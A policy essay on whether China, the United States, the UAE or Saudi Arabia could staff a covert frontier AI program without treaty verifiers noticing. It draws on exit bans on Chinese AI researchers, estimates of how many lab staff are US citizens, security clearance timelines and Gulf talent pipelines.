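Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, the Financial Times reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter (summarized in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026). They could still travel within China, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026).

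The commission prohibited the sale in April. On August 11 Manus announced that it would soon be independent again (CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). The Financial Times then reported that China planned to lift the travel ban once the parties had undone the deal. Xiao had told employees that he expected to return to Singapore soon (Diário de Notícias' *China vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*).

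The two men lived abroad, but a summons brought them back within the government's reach. Other Chinese citizens who work abroad and have relatives or business in China could face the same pressure, which might make them reluctant to talk to a treaty verifier even there. Bloomberg's sources said the wider curbs on AI staff were not necessarily connected with Manus, although officials grew more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the company.

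### What the September rules allow

On July 31, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a new regulation on leaving and entering the country. It took effect on September 15. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the first seven articles in Chinese with an unofficial translation.

Article 4 allows exit bans on three grounds. Bans last six months to three years for fraud over travel documents or illegal border crossing that has led to detention, and for illegal acts abroad that harm national security. The third ground, which is the one relevant to AI, covers citizens who break rules on export control or technology transfer, or "other regulations", in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry and other central departments may forbid them to leave, and the article sets no time limit on these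 bans.

Under Article 6, officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but they need not do so if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher could therefore learn of a ban only at the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that the regulation creates no general duty to ask permission before traveling. The approval system that Bloomberg described must therefore rest on something else, perhaps the rules on state secrets or instructions to employers, and The Business Times treats it as separate from the regulation. Song and Guan add that a ban requires a violation, so officials may not impose one only because of a person's job or employer. They also note that China's exit law already provided a basis for bans, which fits the timing of the Manus case.

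CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from a Japanese trade-control center, describes the power more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans whenever someone may threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific export law. The regulation's wording supports Song and Guan's view that a violation is required, but the phrase "other regulations" covers a great deal. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China uses this power only when cases appear. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentions travel warnings and visa agents but leaves out the technology clause.

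A second set of rules could widen this power. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). The draft would require licenses to export the unpublished source code, designs and training techniques of the most advanced models. Exporters of any listed technology had to register from the day the proposal was announced, before the list was final (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). Published research and openly released models would be exempt.

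Once such techniques are on the list, an engineer who took them abroad without a license could meet the condition for an exit ban. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. An engineer who isn't sure has good reason to say little to foreigners about how a training run went.

### What foreigners would lose

The curbs would affect conferences first. Foreign analysts can get a researcher's name and subject from a paper, but people who meet researchers in person also learn who did the difficult work, who has changed jobs and who is unhappy. Returnees already have teachers and classmates abroad who can supply some of this information. A home-trained researcher may have no foreign acquaintances outside conferences, so losing a few trips could leave very little known about that person abroad. Even approved travelers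 would be cautious because they would have to name everyone they met, and their reports would show Chinese security officials which foreigners were asking questions.

Foreign intelligence services would also lose chances to recruit sources, because an officer can approach a researcher more safely in Vancouver than in Beijing, where the Chinese authorities can watch them both. The services' other methods, such as hacking, don't require the researcher to travel.

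Requiring researchers to get permission to leave makes defection harder, and the family rule means a defector would have to leave family behind. Microsoft's experience suggests how much families matter. In 2024 it offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a move to the United States or three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. According to a Reuters report summarized by Lianhe Zaobao, many senior engineers instead joined Chinese universities and companies, where they could continue doing advanced research and stay near their families. Those engineers were free to take their families abroad, so a researcher who could travel only alone would find it even harder to leave for good.

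Exit controls also weaken a promise of asylum to whistleblowers, who may be unable to leave the country to claim it. Because a ban under Article 6 can be secret, an employee who has decided to report a violation can't be sure of getting through the airport. Reporting first and trying to escape afterward would be very risky.

Of what verifiers lose to these controls, interviews abroad are the easiest to restore. If a treaty gave verifiers the right to interview researchers in Geneva, China could refuse individuals permission to travel under its ordinary controls and claim that the refusal had nothing to do with the treaty. Negotiators could write in an exemption from those controls, so that a refusal would itself be a reason for suspicion. Alternatively, the interviews could be held in China in a building secured by the verifier, as Baker and colleagues propose, but the researcher and the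 researcher's family would still be under the authority of the state that the interview might embarrass.

### Why the effect may be smaller

The controls mainly cover people already known abroad. Bloomberg's sources mentioned start-up founders, company heads and other influential figures, most of whom a verifier could identify from public sources. Stopping Liang Wenfeng from going to Paris, for example, does not hide his identity. The most valuable recruits for a covert program would be young engineers and hardware specialists with little public record, and no report shows that officials have added many such people to the list.

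The curbs of 2025 and 2026 would add little to China's control over anyone who joined a secret program. China has restricted its nuclear scientists' travel for years and could have done the same to AI researchers in classified work without the new measures.

Travel controls have not stopped insiders from talking to foreign reporters. Several people told Bloomberg about the family rule, even though it concerned the most closely watched people in the industry. But talking about travel permits is much less dangerous than revealing a hidden model, and these sources may have wanted to embarrass the government into relaxing the rules.

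Some people leave before the controls apply to them. Bloomberg warned that the policy could force ambitious engineers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and moving abroad. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, from late 2026, describes founders still moving to Singapore, though more discreetly than before. Several recent arrivals cited the reported limits on relatives as a reason not to return. Most of them want American investment, so the travel rules are only part of the explanation. One firm in Singapore has Chinese and Singaporean bosses, but contractors in Chengdu do most of its engineering. Founders like these can tell foreigners about capable engineers who never left China.

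It is too early to measure how many people the curbs are driving out. A growing share of Chinese AI graduates were staying to work in China by 2025, but the country still had a net loss of 1,729 top AI researchers that year, according to Carnegie Endowment figures cited by Lianhe Zaobao. That loss predates the approval system that Bloomberg reported in May 2026. Even if departures rose sharply, a program that needed 300 people could draw on the thousands who remained.

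The controls could still help a covert program by making it normal for researchers not to travel abroad. The program would need about 30 people with experience of large training runs, most of whom work at private labs. If such people normally went abroad every year, a foreign colleague might notice when one of them stopped. After officials had refused or discouraged many trips for several years, the same absence would mean little. The controls would help in this way only if they reach working engineers as well as founders, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

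### American limits on travel and foreign contact

The United States also restricts scientists who know secrets. Since 2017, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence has required people with access to classified information to submit an itinerary and, with minor exceptions, get approval before private trips abroad. They must also report contact with foreign intelligence services and close, continuing relationships with foreigners. These rules cover cleared scientists at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including nuclear weapons designers. The department also bars laboratory staff from joining talent-recruitment programs sponsored by the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

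| | China: approval for AI staff | China: exit ban on technology grounds | United States: staff with clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Unnamed sources | Published regulation | Published directive |
| Who it covers | People officials consider important, and some of their relatives | Citizens whose violation may endanger industrial or technological security | People with access to classified information |
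| Requirement | Approval before going abroad | Stay in China | Approval before most private trips, and reports of some foreign contacts |
| If the person goes anyway | Unknown | Border officers stop them | They may lose their clearance |

The penalties differ a great deal. An American who ignores the directive may lose a clearance and the job that depends on it, but the directive doesn't let border officers stop that person from leaving. The US government can go further in individual cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the State Department's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had been exposing the agency's operatives abroad.

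The American rules cover only people who have accepted access to secrets, and they don't require relatives to ask permission to travel. They don't cover an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who has no clearance, whereas Bloomberg described Chinese officials choosing people at private companies for their importance. If the US government started a covert program, it could put everyone in it under the clearance rules, and foreign interviewers would have almost as little access to them as to their Chinese counterparts. But before joining, those engineers would have been free to attend conferences and make friends abroad, so more foreigners would probably know them and notice if they stopped coming.

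## The United States and a program open only to citizens

American AI companies employ many foreigners. A secret American program would therefore have to exclude foreigners, including some of the best people already in the country, or trust citizens of other states, including rivals, to keep it secret. No company publishes how many of its staff are citizens, so any estimate has to rely on indirect figures.

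### Where the staff of American labs come from

In The Economist's sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, roughly 35 percent of those at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and about as many earned it in the United States. In the 2019 sample, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, the shares were 27 percent for China, 31 percent for the United States, and 11 percent each for Europe and India. The American share has changed little, while the Chinese share has grown and the combined share of other countries has fallen.

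Conference authors include professors and students, and there are fewer figures for company staff. The Economist looked up 483 people credited on GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among engineers is probably higher. When Meta announced a new superintelligence lab in 2025, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. Meta was recruiting the people it thought most capable, so foreigners may be most common among the people a covert program would want, though one leaked list is weak evidence for this.

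Two other figures cover all foreigners. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes an unnamed senior researcher at a leading American lab who put the foreign-born share of its researchers at "well over 50%" and said that many were Chinese nationals. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), CSET found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes Americans who studied abroad, so it overstates the share of foreigners.

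### Do Chinese researchers stay?

Most Chinese researchers in America seem to have stayed, so departures have not forced its labs to learn to manage without them. In a December 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

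In the past, about 90 percent of the Chinese who came to America for a doctorate stayed long term. The new figure of 87 percent is close to that, even though the six years included visa restrictions, a pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. With only 100 people in the group, the true share could easily be several points higher or lower. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified employers by where they are headquartered, so the 87 could include researchers at an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

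The study covers people who were already established in 2019. It can't show whether a student who arrived in 2023 will stay, and it leaves out those who never came. Based on the 2022 conference figures, Sheehan and Zhuang think that group is growing. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. American labs may therefore find fewer Chinese recruits in the 2030s, but the Chinese researchers they rely on today have mostly stayed.

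Some of the 87 have probably become American citizens since 2019, though Sheehan and Zhuang did not record citizenship. The ten who went to China matter because they all know former colleagues in America by name. Two of them founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

### An estimate of the citizens

Estimating how many American citizens could join a covert program requires three numbers: the size of the American labs' technical staff, the share of that staff who are citizens, and the share of those citizens who have experience with large training runs.

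The contributor lists for GPT-5 (470 people), Llama 3 (529) and Gemini 1.5 (1,135) add up to 2,134, which gives a low figure of 2,100. The high figure starts with MIRI's estimate of 5,000 technical staff at the world's top companies and subtracts the 544 people credited on the three Chinese models MIRI counted, which leaves about 4,500. The middle figure of 3,000 starts with the low figure and assumes another 900 people at Anthropic, xAI and other companies that publish no lists.

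Based on The Economist's figures, about 35 of every 100 staff would have an American first degree. If five of those were foreigners who came to America for college, 30 would be citizens. Some of the other 65 have become citizens since immigrating. If one in six had, they would add about ten, bringing the citizen share to 40 percent. The low figure of 30 percent assumes that none of the 65 have become citizens, and the high figure of 50 percent assumes that nearly a third have. For large-run experience, the table uses a guess of one third, the same as the middle estimate for the Chinese labs.

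| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at American labs | 2,100 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Share who are citizens | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Citizens | 630 | 1,200 | 2,250 |
| Of these, with large-run experience | 210 | 400 | 750 |

On numbers alone, the United States passes the first test. The middle version of a covert program needs 300 people, 30 of them with experience with large training runs. Even the low estimate of available citizens is twice that size and includes seven times as many experienced people.

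The weakest step is using first degrees as a proxy for citizenship, which counts a Canadian who went to Stanford as American and an American who went to McGill as foreign. The 35 percent also comes from a conference where academics are more likely to publish than company staff, and if GPT-5's contributors are typical of the companies, the share of citizens is higher than that. Other errors make the estimate too high. OpenAI's and Google's lists include people who don't build models, engineers who change employers appear twice, and Google DeepMind is based in London, so some people on the Gemini list don't work in the United States.

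A program that needs a few hundred people depends on how many young Americans enter the field rather than on their share of it, and that number has grown. NeurIPS papers provide a partial check. People with American first degrees fell from 20 percent of sampled authors in 2019 to 12 percent in 2025, but the conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and, according to KrASIA, 5,290 in 2025, and the average paper had more authors. Scaling up the two samples gives about 1,100 author places for people with American first degrees in 2019 and more than 4,000 in 2025. Some people hold several of those places, so the number of individuals is smaller.

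Data-center staff would be easier to find. Lawfare reports that the administration wants to train more electricians and heating and cooling technicians, and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, talked mostly about them when asked about recruiting the world's best AI talent.

### When the government barred foreigners from two models

The government briefly tried something like a citizens-only rule in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals everywhere from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off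 for everyone. Two weeks later the department let the company release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," Fortune (2026) reported, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls.

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought that applying the same rule to every lab could make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. He wrote within hours of the order. The episode did not test his view, because it lasted less than three weeks, it concerned models Anthropic had already finished, and the company did not publish how many employees lost access. Green card holders were exempt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful* reports that this spared Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, despite rumors to the contrary.

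The exemption matters because export rules count a green-card holder as a "US person", while security clearances normally require citizenship. A program that took anyone who satisfied the export rules would therefore have a larger pool than the table gives, but it would also take more risk. In October 2026 police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, so he would have met the export rule but not a citizenship rule. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room.

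### How long a clearance takes

A security clearance is the government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), examines the clearance process as part of how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, such as a stolen model or a large cyberattack. A secret development program would have to clear its staff through the same system.

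A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A project like this would probably fall under sensitive compartmented information, a category with extra controls. A Top Secret clearance with access to that category takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbors, colleagues and former employers. Hiring takes another three to six months even under the government's faster procedures. If hiring and clearance ran one after the other, an engineer who agreed to join in January could start work between that autumn and the middle of the following year.

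The government can shorten the wait with interim clearances, which let people start after a first review of their paperwork. Experts told LawAI that these save several months, but that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

Clearance also shrinks the pool. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years. LawAI expects the strict standard to exclude or discourage people from Silicon Valley in particular. Clearance guidelines also cover foreign contacts, which almost every engineer at an American lab has because many of their colleagues are foreign. Pay is another obstacle, because lab staff receive much of theirs in shares, which conflict-of-interest rules might require a new federal employee to sell. Contractors' staff are mostly exempt from those rules, so a covert program would probably hire through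 a contractor.

LawAI gives no refusal rates for AI engineers, but we can work out what share of the citizens at the labs would have to agree to join and then pass. To fill 300 posts, the program would need one in four of the 1,200 citizens in the middle estimate. Under the low estimate it would need nearly one in two, which seems too much to expect. The program could instead take only its 30 experienced people from the labs, or one in thirteen of the 400, and find the other 270 in universities, the software industry, defense contractors and government. Most of these 270 would need teaching, but some would already have clearances.

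The government could also clear people before it needed them. LawAI recommends a national AI reserve corps, whose members would be vetted in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and train together until the government called them up. The corps would serve openly, in emergencies. But a government that later decided to cheat on an agreement would have a list of capable, already vetted citizens, which foreign intelligence services would also want.

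### Proposals for a national project

Americans have been proposing a government-backed AGI project since at least 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential essay predicting that the government would take over the most advanced AI work. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The original Manhattan Project relied heavily on scientists who had recently fled Europe.

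Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project could be built and protected, and interviewed more than 100 people in AI, intelligence, construction and law. They want a highly secure data center far from any city, continuous monitoring of staff, and counterintelligence operations against rival projects. They are advocates, and they write that the window to act "is closing fast." Many of their most alarming claims, including that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, rest on unnamed sources, and they have redacted parts of the text. Readers can't check much of this evidence, which the brothers selected to support a policy.

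Yet Harris and Harris want the government to "vet, clear, and hire top talent from other countries" for the project, because so many of the best researchers come from abroad. One tool would be Limited Access Authorization, an existing procedure that gives non-citizens access to some classified information. Since Harris and Harris also advocate such strict security, their support for hiring foreigners suggests they think citizens alone would build a worse model, or build it more slowly.

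They also raise a doubt about some citizens, because former intelligence officers told them that Chinese security services pressure ethnic Chinese abroad, including Americans, through relatives in China. A program that rejected naturalized citizens from China for this reason would lose few people. In the middle estimate, about 300 of the 1,200 citizens are naturalized, and perhaps 160 of those have a first degree from China. But the 160 probably include some very experienced people, and rejecting them would create resentment among staff who already know something about the project. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

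Eleven senators would go further than Gladstone. In late 2025 President Trump directed the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, a public effort to speed up AI development at the national laboratories. The senators then asked the department to bar Chinese citizens from the laboratories altogether, arguing that Chinese law obliges them to help China's intelligence services and that no vetting could make up for this. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs over AI* (2026) says that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year. Clearance here must mean permission to enter and work at the sites, since foreigners can't ordinarily hold a security clearance.

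The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm," arguing that it shrinks American research and speeds up China's efforts to manage without the United States. Just Security published a proposal to match security checks to each employee's level of access. Most staff would need only basic screening, while the few who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards would face close scrutiny regardless of citizenship.

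This argument is persuasive for the American AI industry, but less so for a secret program of 300 people, which would not need to keep the whole country attractive to foreign students and would gain more from excluding anyone with a reason to tell another government. Excluding foreigners would lower the quality of the staff, though. If David Luan is right that ten of the best people are worth more than a hundred middling ones, losing a few leading foreign researchers could matter more than losing several hundred good engineers.

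None of these proposals calls for breaking an agreement, and most would leave the project's existence public. A government can guard a publicly known project with fences and clearances, but a covert program would also have to hide its existence from other governments.

### What Beijing could see

Chinese analysts could start with the public sources The Economist used to trace the education of 483 GPT-5 contributors. They could also ask researchers who have returned to China, some of whom now lead Chinese labs and used to work with the Americans in question. Few Americans know the engineers at DeepSeek that well. Staff at companies that publish no contributor lists, such as Anthropic, are harder to trace, and even a careful search of professional profiles would probably miss some of them.

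Nobody has measured how many of the 1,200 citizens are unknown abroad. If a quarter were, the program would have to recruit all 300 of them. It could not realistically staff itself with unknown people from the labs alone. It might find 30 unknown people among the 400 with large-run experience, although the most skilled of the 400 are probably also the best known.

Their departure would be hard to hide. Harris and Harris say that hiring in Silicon Valley runs on social networks that outsiders can often follow, and that gossip there is a surprisingly reliable guide to what the labs will do next. In 2020, when they were independent researchers with no official position, they were already hearing about unreleased training runs. If 30 experienced engineers left three companies within a few months and none of them announced a new job, their friends would talk about it. Security clearance checks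 would add to the talk, because investigators would question every recruit's neighbors and former managers at about the same time.

An agreement that limited frontier models might make departures for a secret program less conspicuous. The companies would have to cut or reassign many of the people who train those models, and engineers would be leaving every month for universities, start-ups and other industries, so thirty more departures would hardly stand out. However, a verifier would have good reason to follow the careers of people who had trained frontier models, and Chinese intelligence could do so before the treaty took effect.

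The agreement would also weaken the objection that top engineers would not move to a remote, closed site. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* in 2025 that they would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. Under a treaty, no start-up could legally offer them frontier work. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, said in the same article that only small groups working directly with the most sensitive parts of a model would need the strictest rules. That is true of preventing theft, but a covert program also has to hide its existence, so it would have to control everyone who knows about it.

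The government could also leave its recruits in their current labs, as China could at DeepSeek. In an American lab, they would work near many foreigners, who might wonder what was behind a locked door and could mention it after returning home. But restricted rooms may soon become common. Companies in other industries already keep foreign staff away from export-controlled technology, and Just Security's contributors want AI labs to do the same. They expect that labs would have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting among the kinds of assistance that federal agencies may offer AI companies. If labs routinely had citizens-only rooms and federal background checks, neither would be a sign of a secret model.

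American staff and companies are also used to speaking out. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. and published its objections that evening, and Albergotti's article appeared before 1 a.m. Aschenbrenner criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo, and after the company dismissed him, allegedly for leaking, he published his essay. Several lab employees told Harris and Harris about their security concerns.

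The people in these cases were criticizing a company or resisting an unclassified order. A cleared engineer who revealed a secret program could go to prison, and many would regard the program as a patriotic duty. But an American who thought the government was breaking a treaty and endangering the world could go to a reporter or a member of Congress, or travel abroad to tell a foreign verifier. One such person among 300 would be enough to expose the program. Chinese engineers under exit control have far fewer ways to report a violation.

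## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have oil money, cheap energy and a growing supply of American chips, but few citizens who build AI models. The Emirates has roughly a million citizens, about a tenth of its residents, and Saudi Arabia has about 19 million.

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have few leading AI researchers. The Economist counts 28 in the Emirates and ten in Saudi Arabia, against 157 in Singapore, 1,810 in the United States and 2,152 in China. Online copies of its chart list the numbers separately from the country names, so these figures depend on matching the two lists in order. The match is probably right, because it gives China 37 percent of the total, the same share as in the article's text. The counts add up to about 5,760, slightly more than the 5,290 papers that the 2025 NeurIPS conference reportedly accepted, which suggests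 that the chart counts one lead author per paper. It sorts people by where they work, so the 28 in the Emirates probably include many foreigners.

### Abu Dhabi's labs

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, came close to the frontier in 2023 with Falcon-180B. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) ranks it among the three best language models in the world, beside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large, though this is the developers' own judgment. They trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, which gave the people who ran the job experience with large training runs. Three of the developers, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, later took that experience to a start-up they founded, Adaptive ML.

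The institute's recent models are much smaller. In October 2026 it released a model for Emirati Arabic with 7 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as Falcon-180B, and a speech model with 1.6 billion, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at the institute's AI center, told the Emirati state news agency that Falcon shows how developers can build advanced AI without vast computing resources (WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026)). Building small models makes sense for a government that wants useful software, but it gives the staff less practice using thousands of chips.

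Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the Emirati president, heads the council that oversees the institute, and Najwa Aaraj is its chief executive. The announcements don't give the number of citizens on the research staff. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi 2026), a post introducing the dialect model, lists Omar Saif Alkaabi and Maitha Alhammadi among its co-authors. Their family names are common among Emiratis, which is weak evidence of citizenship, and one would most expect to find citizens working on a model of the local dialect.

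The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, has kept building larger models. Its president, Eric Xing, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and its provost, Timothy Baldwin, came from the University of Melbourne. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the university's December 2025 open model approached the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The largest model in *K2-Horizon*, released in November 2026, has 375 billion parameters. In its developers' tests against four open models released around the same time, it came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks but was weaker in expert-level science. Those four did not include the strongest American models, so K2-Horizon is probably some way behind the frontier.

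The K2-Horizon contributor list names 94 people, including 77 core contributors. Thirteen of the core contributors worked on pre-training engineering and infrastructure. The list does not include nationalities, and some contributors may never have lived in the Emirates, because the university's model institute also has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris.

These people have learned a lot about what goes wrong in large training runs. In the biggest run, the model's error rate often jumped suddenly. Engineers usually restarted from the latest saved state, but 40 times they had to go back further. At one stretch they restarted more than forty times from the same point. The developers published their code, training logs and saved states, so Emirati students could study every failure. But students learn much less from reading about a repair than from making one, and engineers in any other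 country can read the same logs.

The university's Arabic models depend on foreign partners too. It built the models in *Jais 3* (2026) with Cerebras, an American chip company, and Inception, part of the Emirati technology group G42. The team trained the finished K2-Horizon models further on Arabic, so most of the large-scale work had already been done.

Less is known about G42's own staff. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, attended MBZUAI's 2026 graduation. The group would probably contribute mainly computing power to a covert program. In May 2025 it announced a large data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners including OpenAI, and those partners would want to know how the chips were being used.

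### ALLaM and Humain

Saudi Arabia's main language models are called ALLaM. The Saudi Data and AI Authority adapted a model already trained on English to Arabic by expanding its vocabulary and training it further on text in both languages (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024, *ALLaM*). This takes less computing power than training a frontier model from scratch, but it gives engineers less experience with large training runs.

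The ALLaM team may include more citizens than the Abu Dhabi teams. Several of the first authors have family names that are common in Saudi Arabia, such as Alzahrani and Alotaibi, though the paper doesn't give nationalities. *Sovereign Large Language Models* reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organizations helped compile the training data, but few of those experts would have needed to know how to train a model. IBM is a partner in the project.

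Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, has offered ALLaM in a chat application since 2025. Its first chief executive, Tareq Amin, came from the digital arm of Aramco, the state oil company. Humain has ordered large numbers of American chips. It is unclear how many of its engineers are Saudi.

### When could citizens fill a team?

MBZUAI gives the best figures on how fast the Emirates is training its own specialists. Its class of 2026, the fifth and largest, had 140 graduates from 23 countries, 30 of them Emirati, according to Zawya's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026). Only 11 graduates earned doctorates, and the rest earned master's degrees.

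The low estimate for a covert program is 90 researchers and engineers plus ten veterans of large training runs, and the middle estimate is 270 plus 30 veterans. The table shows when MBZUAI could supply the researchers and engineers if it kept graduating 30 Emiratis a year. It assumes that about 100 Emiratis had graduated by 2026, since the earlier classes were smaller. The share of graduates who become good enough is a guess, so the table has one row for a generous guess and one for a cautious guess.

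| Emirati graduates who become capable of the work | 90 people | 270 people |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 2029 | 2041 |
| One in five | 2038 | 2068 |

These dates may be too late, because citizens also study elsewhere. Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi had 1,066 graduates in 2026, including 193 with doctorates, according to WAM's *Under patronage of UAE President, Theyab bin Zayed attends Khalifa University* (2026). The total covers all subjects, from medicine to petroleum engineering, and WAM doesn't report how many graduates were Emirati. If Khalifa and foreign universities together doubled the yearly supply, the generous date for 270 people would move from 2041 to 2034. But the calculation assumes that every capable graduate would join the program, leaving none for the government's public AI projects or for private companies.

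Finding veterans of large training runs is a separate problem. Ten Emiratis could plausibly gain that experience within a few years by working beside the foreigners at MBZUAI. A citizens-only program would then depend on ten people who had all learned from the same foreign colleagues.

The government could also naturalize its foreign staff. Since 2021 the Emirates has allowed officials to nominate scientists and other professionals for citizenship, and those naturalized may keep their original nationality. Naturalizing 200 researchers would formally give the program enough citizens, but their former colleagues would still know them, and their ties to their first country would be no weaker.

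Saudi Arabia has better long-term prospects than the UAE because it has many more citizens. It has sent well over 100,000 students to foreign universities on government scholarships since 2005, and at least one Saudi citizen has worked as an engineer at OpenAI. A national campaign aims to teach a million Saudis about AI, but a short introductory course does not prepare people to train a frontier model. Without graduate figures like MBZUAI's, any estimate of when Saudi Arabia could staff a team would be a guess.

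### The three tests

The United Arab Emirates fails the first test today, and Saudi Arabia probably does too, mainly because they lack people with experience in large training runs. Libya's nuclear program similarly had money but too few scientists.

A small talent pool also makes the second test harder. A verifier would have to list only a few hundred Emirati specialists, compared with many thousands in China, and could find many of them through former classmates. The 30 Emiratis in MBZUAI's class of 2026 had 110 foreign classmates. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, the class included students from China, India and the United States, so those governments could ask their own citizens for names. Saudis who studied abroad on scholarships also have foreign classmates and teachers.

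Both governments have more control over their citizens than a democracy does, which would help them keep a program secret. But recruiting the staff unnoticed would be difficult. If 100 of the Emirates' few hundred specialists left their jobs at once, the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI would lose a large part of their Emirati staff, and the foreigners who stayed would notice.

### Why foreign staff are a risk

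Either state could make up for its shortage of citizens by hiring foreigners, as both already do openly, but a covert program would then be exposed in ways that a Chinese program staffed by Chinese citizens would not be.

A foreign employee's home government can question them when they visit, threaten to prosecute them, or offer them protection in return for information. The American and Chinese governments are the most likely to want that information, and many of the researchers worth hiring are citizens of one or the other country. Under a treaty, both countries could make it a crime for their citizens to work on a forbidden model abroad.

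Foreign employees also have somewhere else to live. Most go to the Gulf on a contract, and when it ends they go home or take another job, as the founders of Adaptive ML did. An engineer with a house in Toronto can report a violation from there without needing permission to travel. A Gulf government could try to stop foreign engineers from leaving, but their families would contact an embassy, and a detained engineer would attract more attention than one who had resigned.

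Many of these people have also worked for American or Chinese companies, and their former colleagues there know their skills. If a well-known specialist in large training runs moved to Riyadh and published nothing for two years, those colleagues could probably guess what the specialist was working on.

### How long Project Raven stayed secret

Hired teams have kept secrets before, including one employed by the Emirates. In 2008 the country hired the consultancy of Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, to help create a secret surveillance unit. A Reuters investigation, which the Taipei Times reprinted in 2019, drew on more than 10,000 of the unit's documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. The unit, which the Americans called Project Raven, began with eight American contractors at a small airport in Abu Dhabi and later moved into a series of converted mansions.

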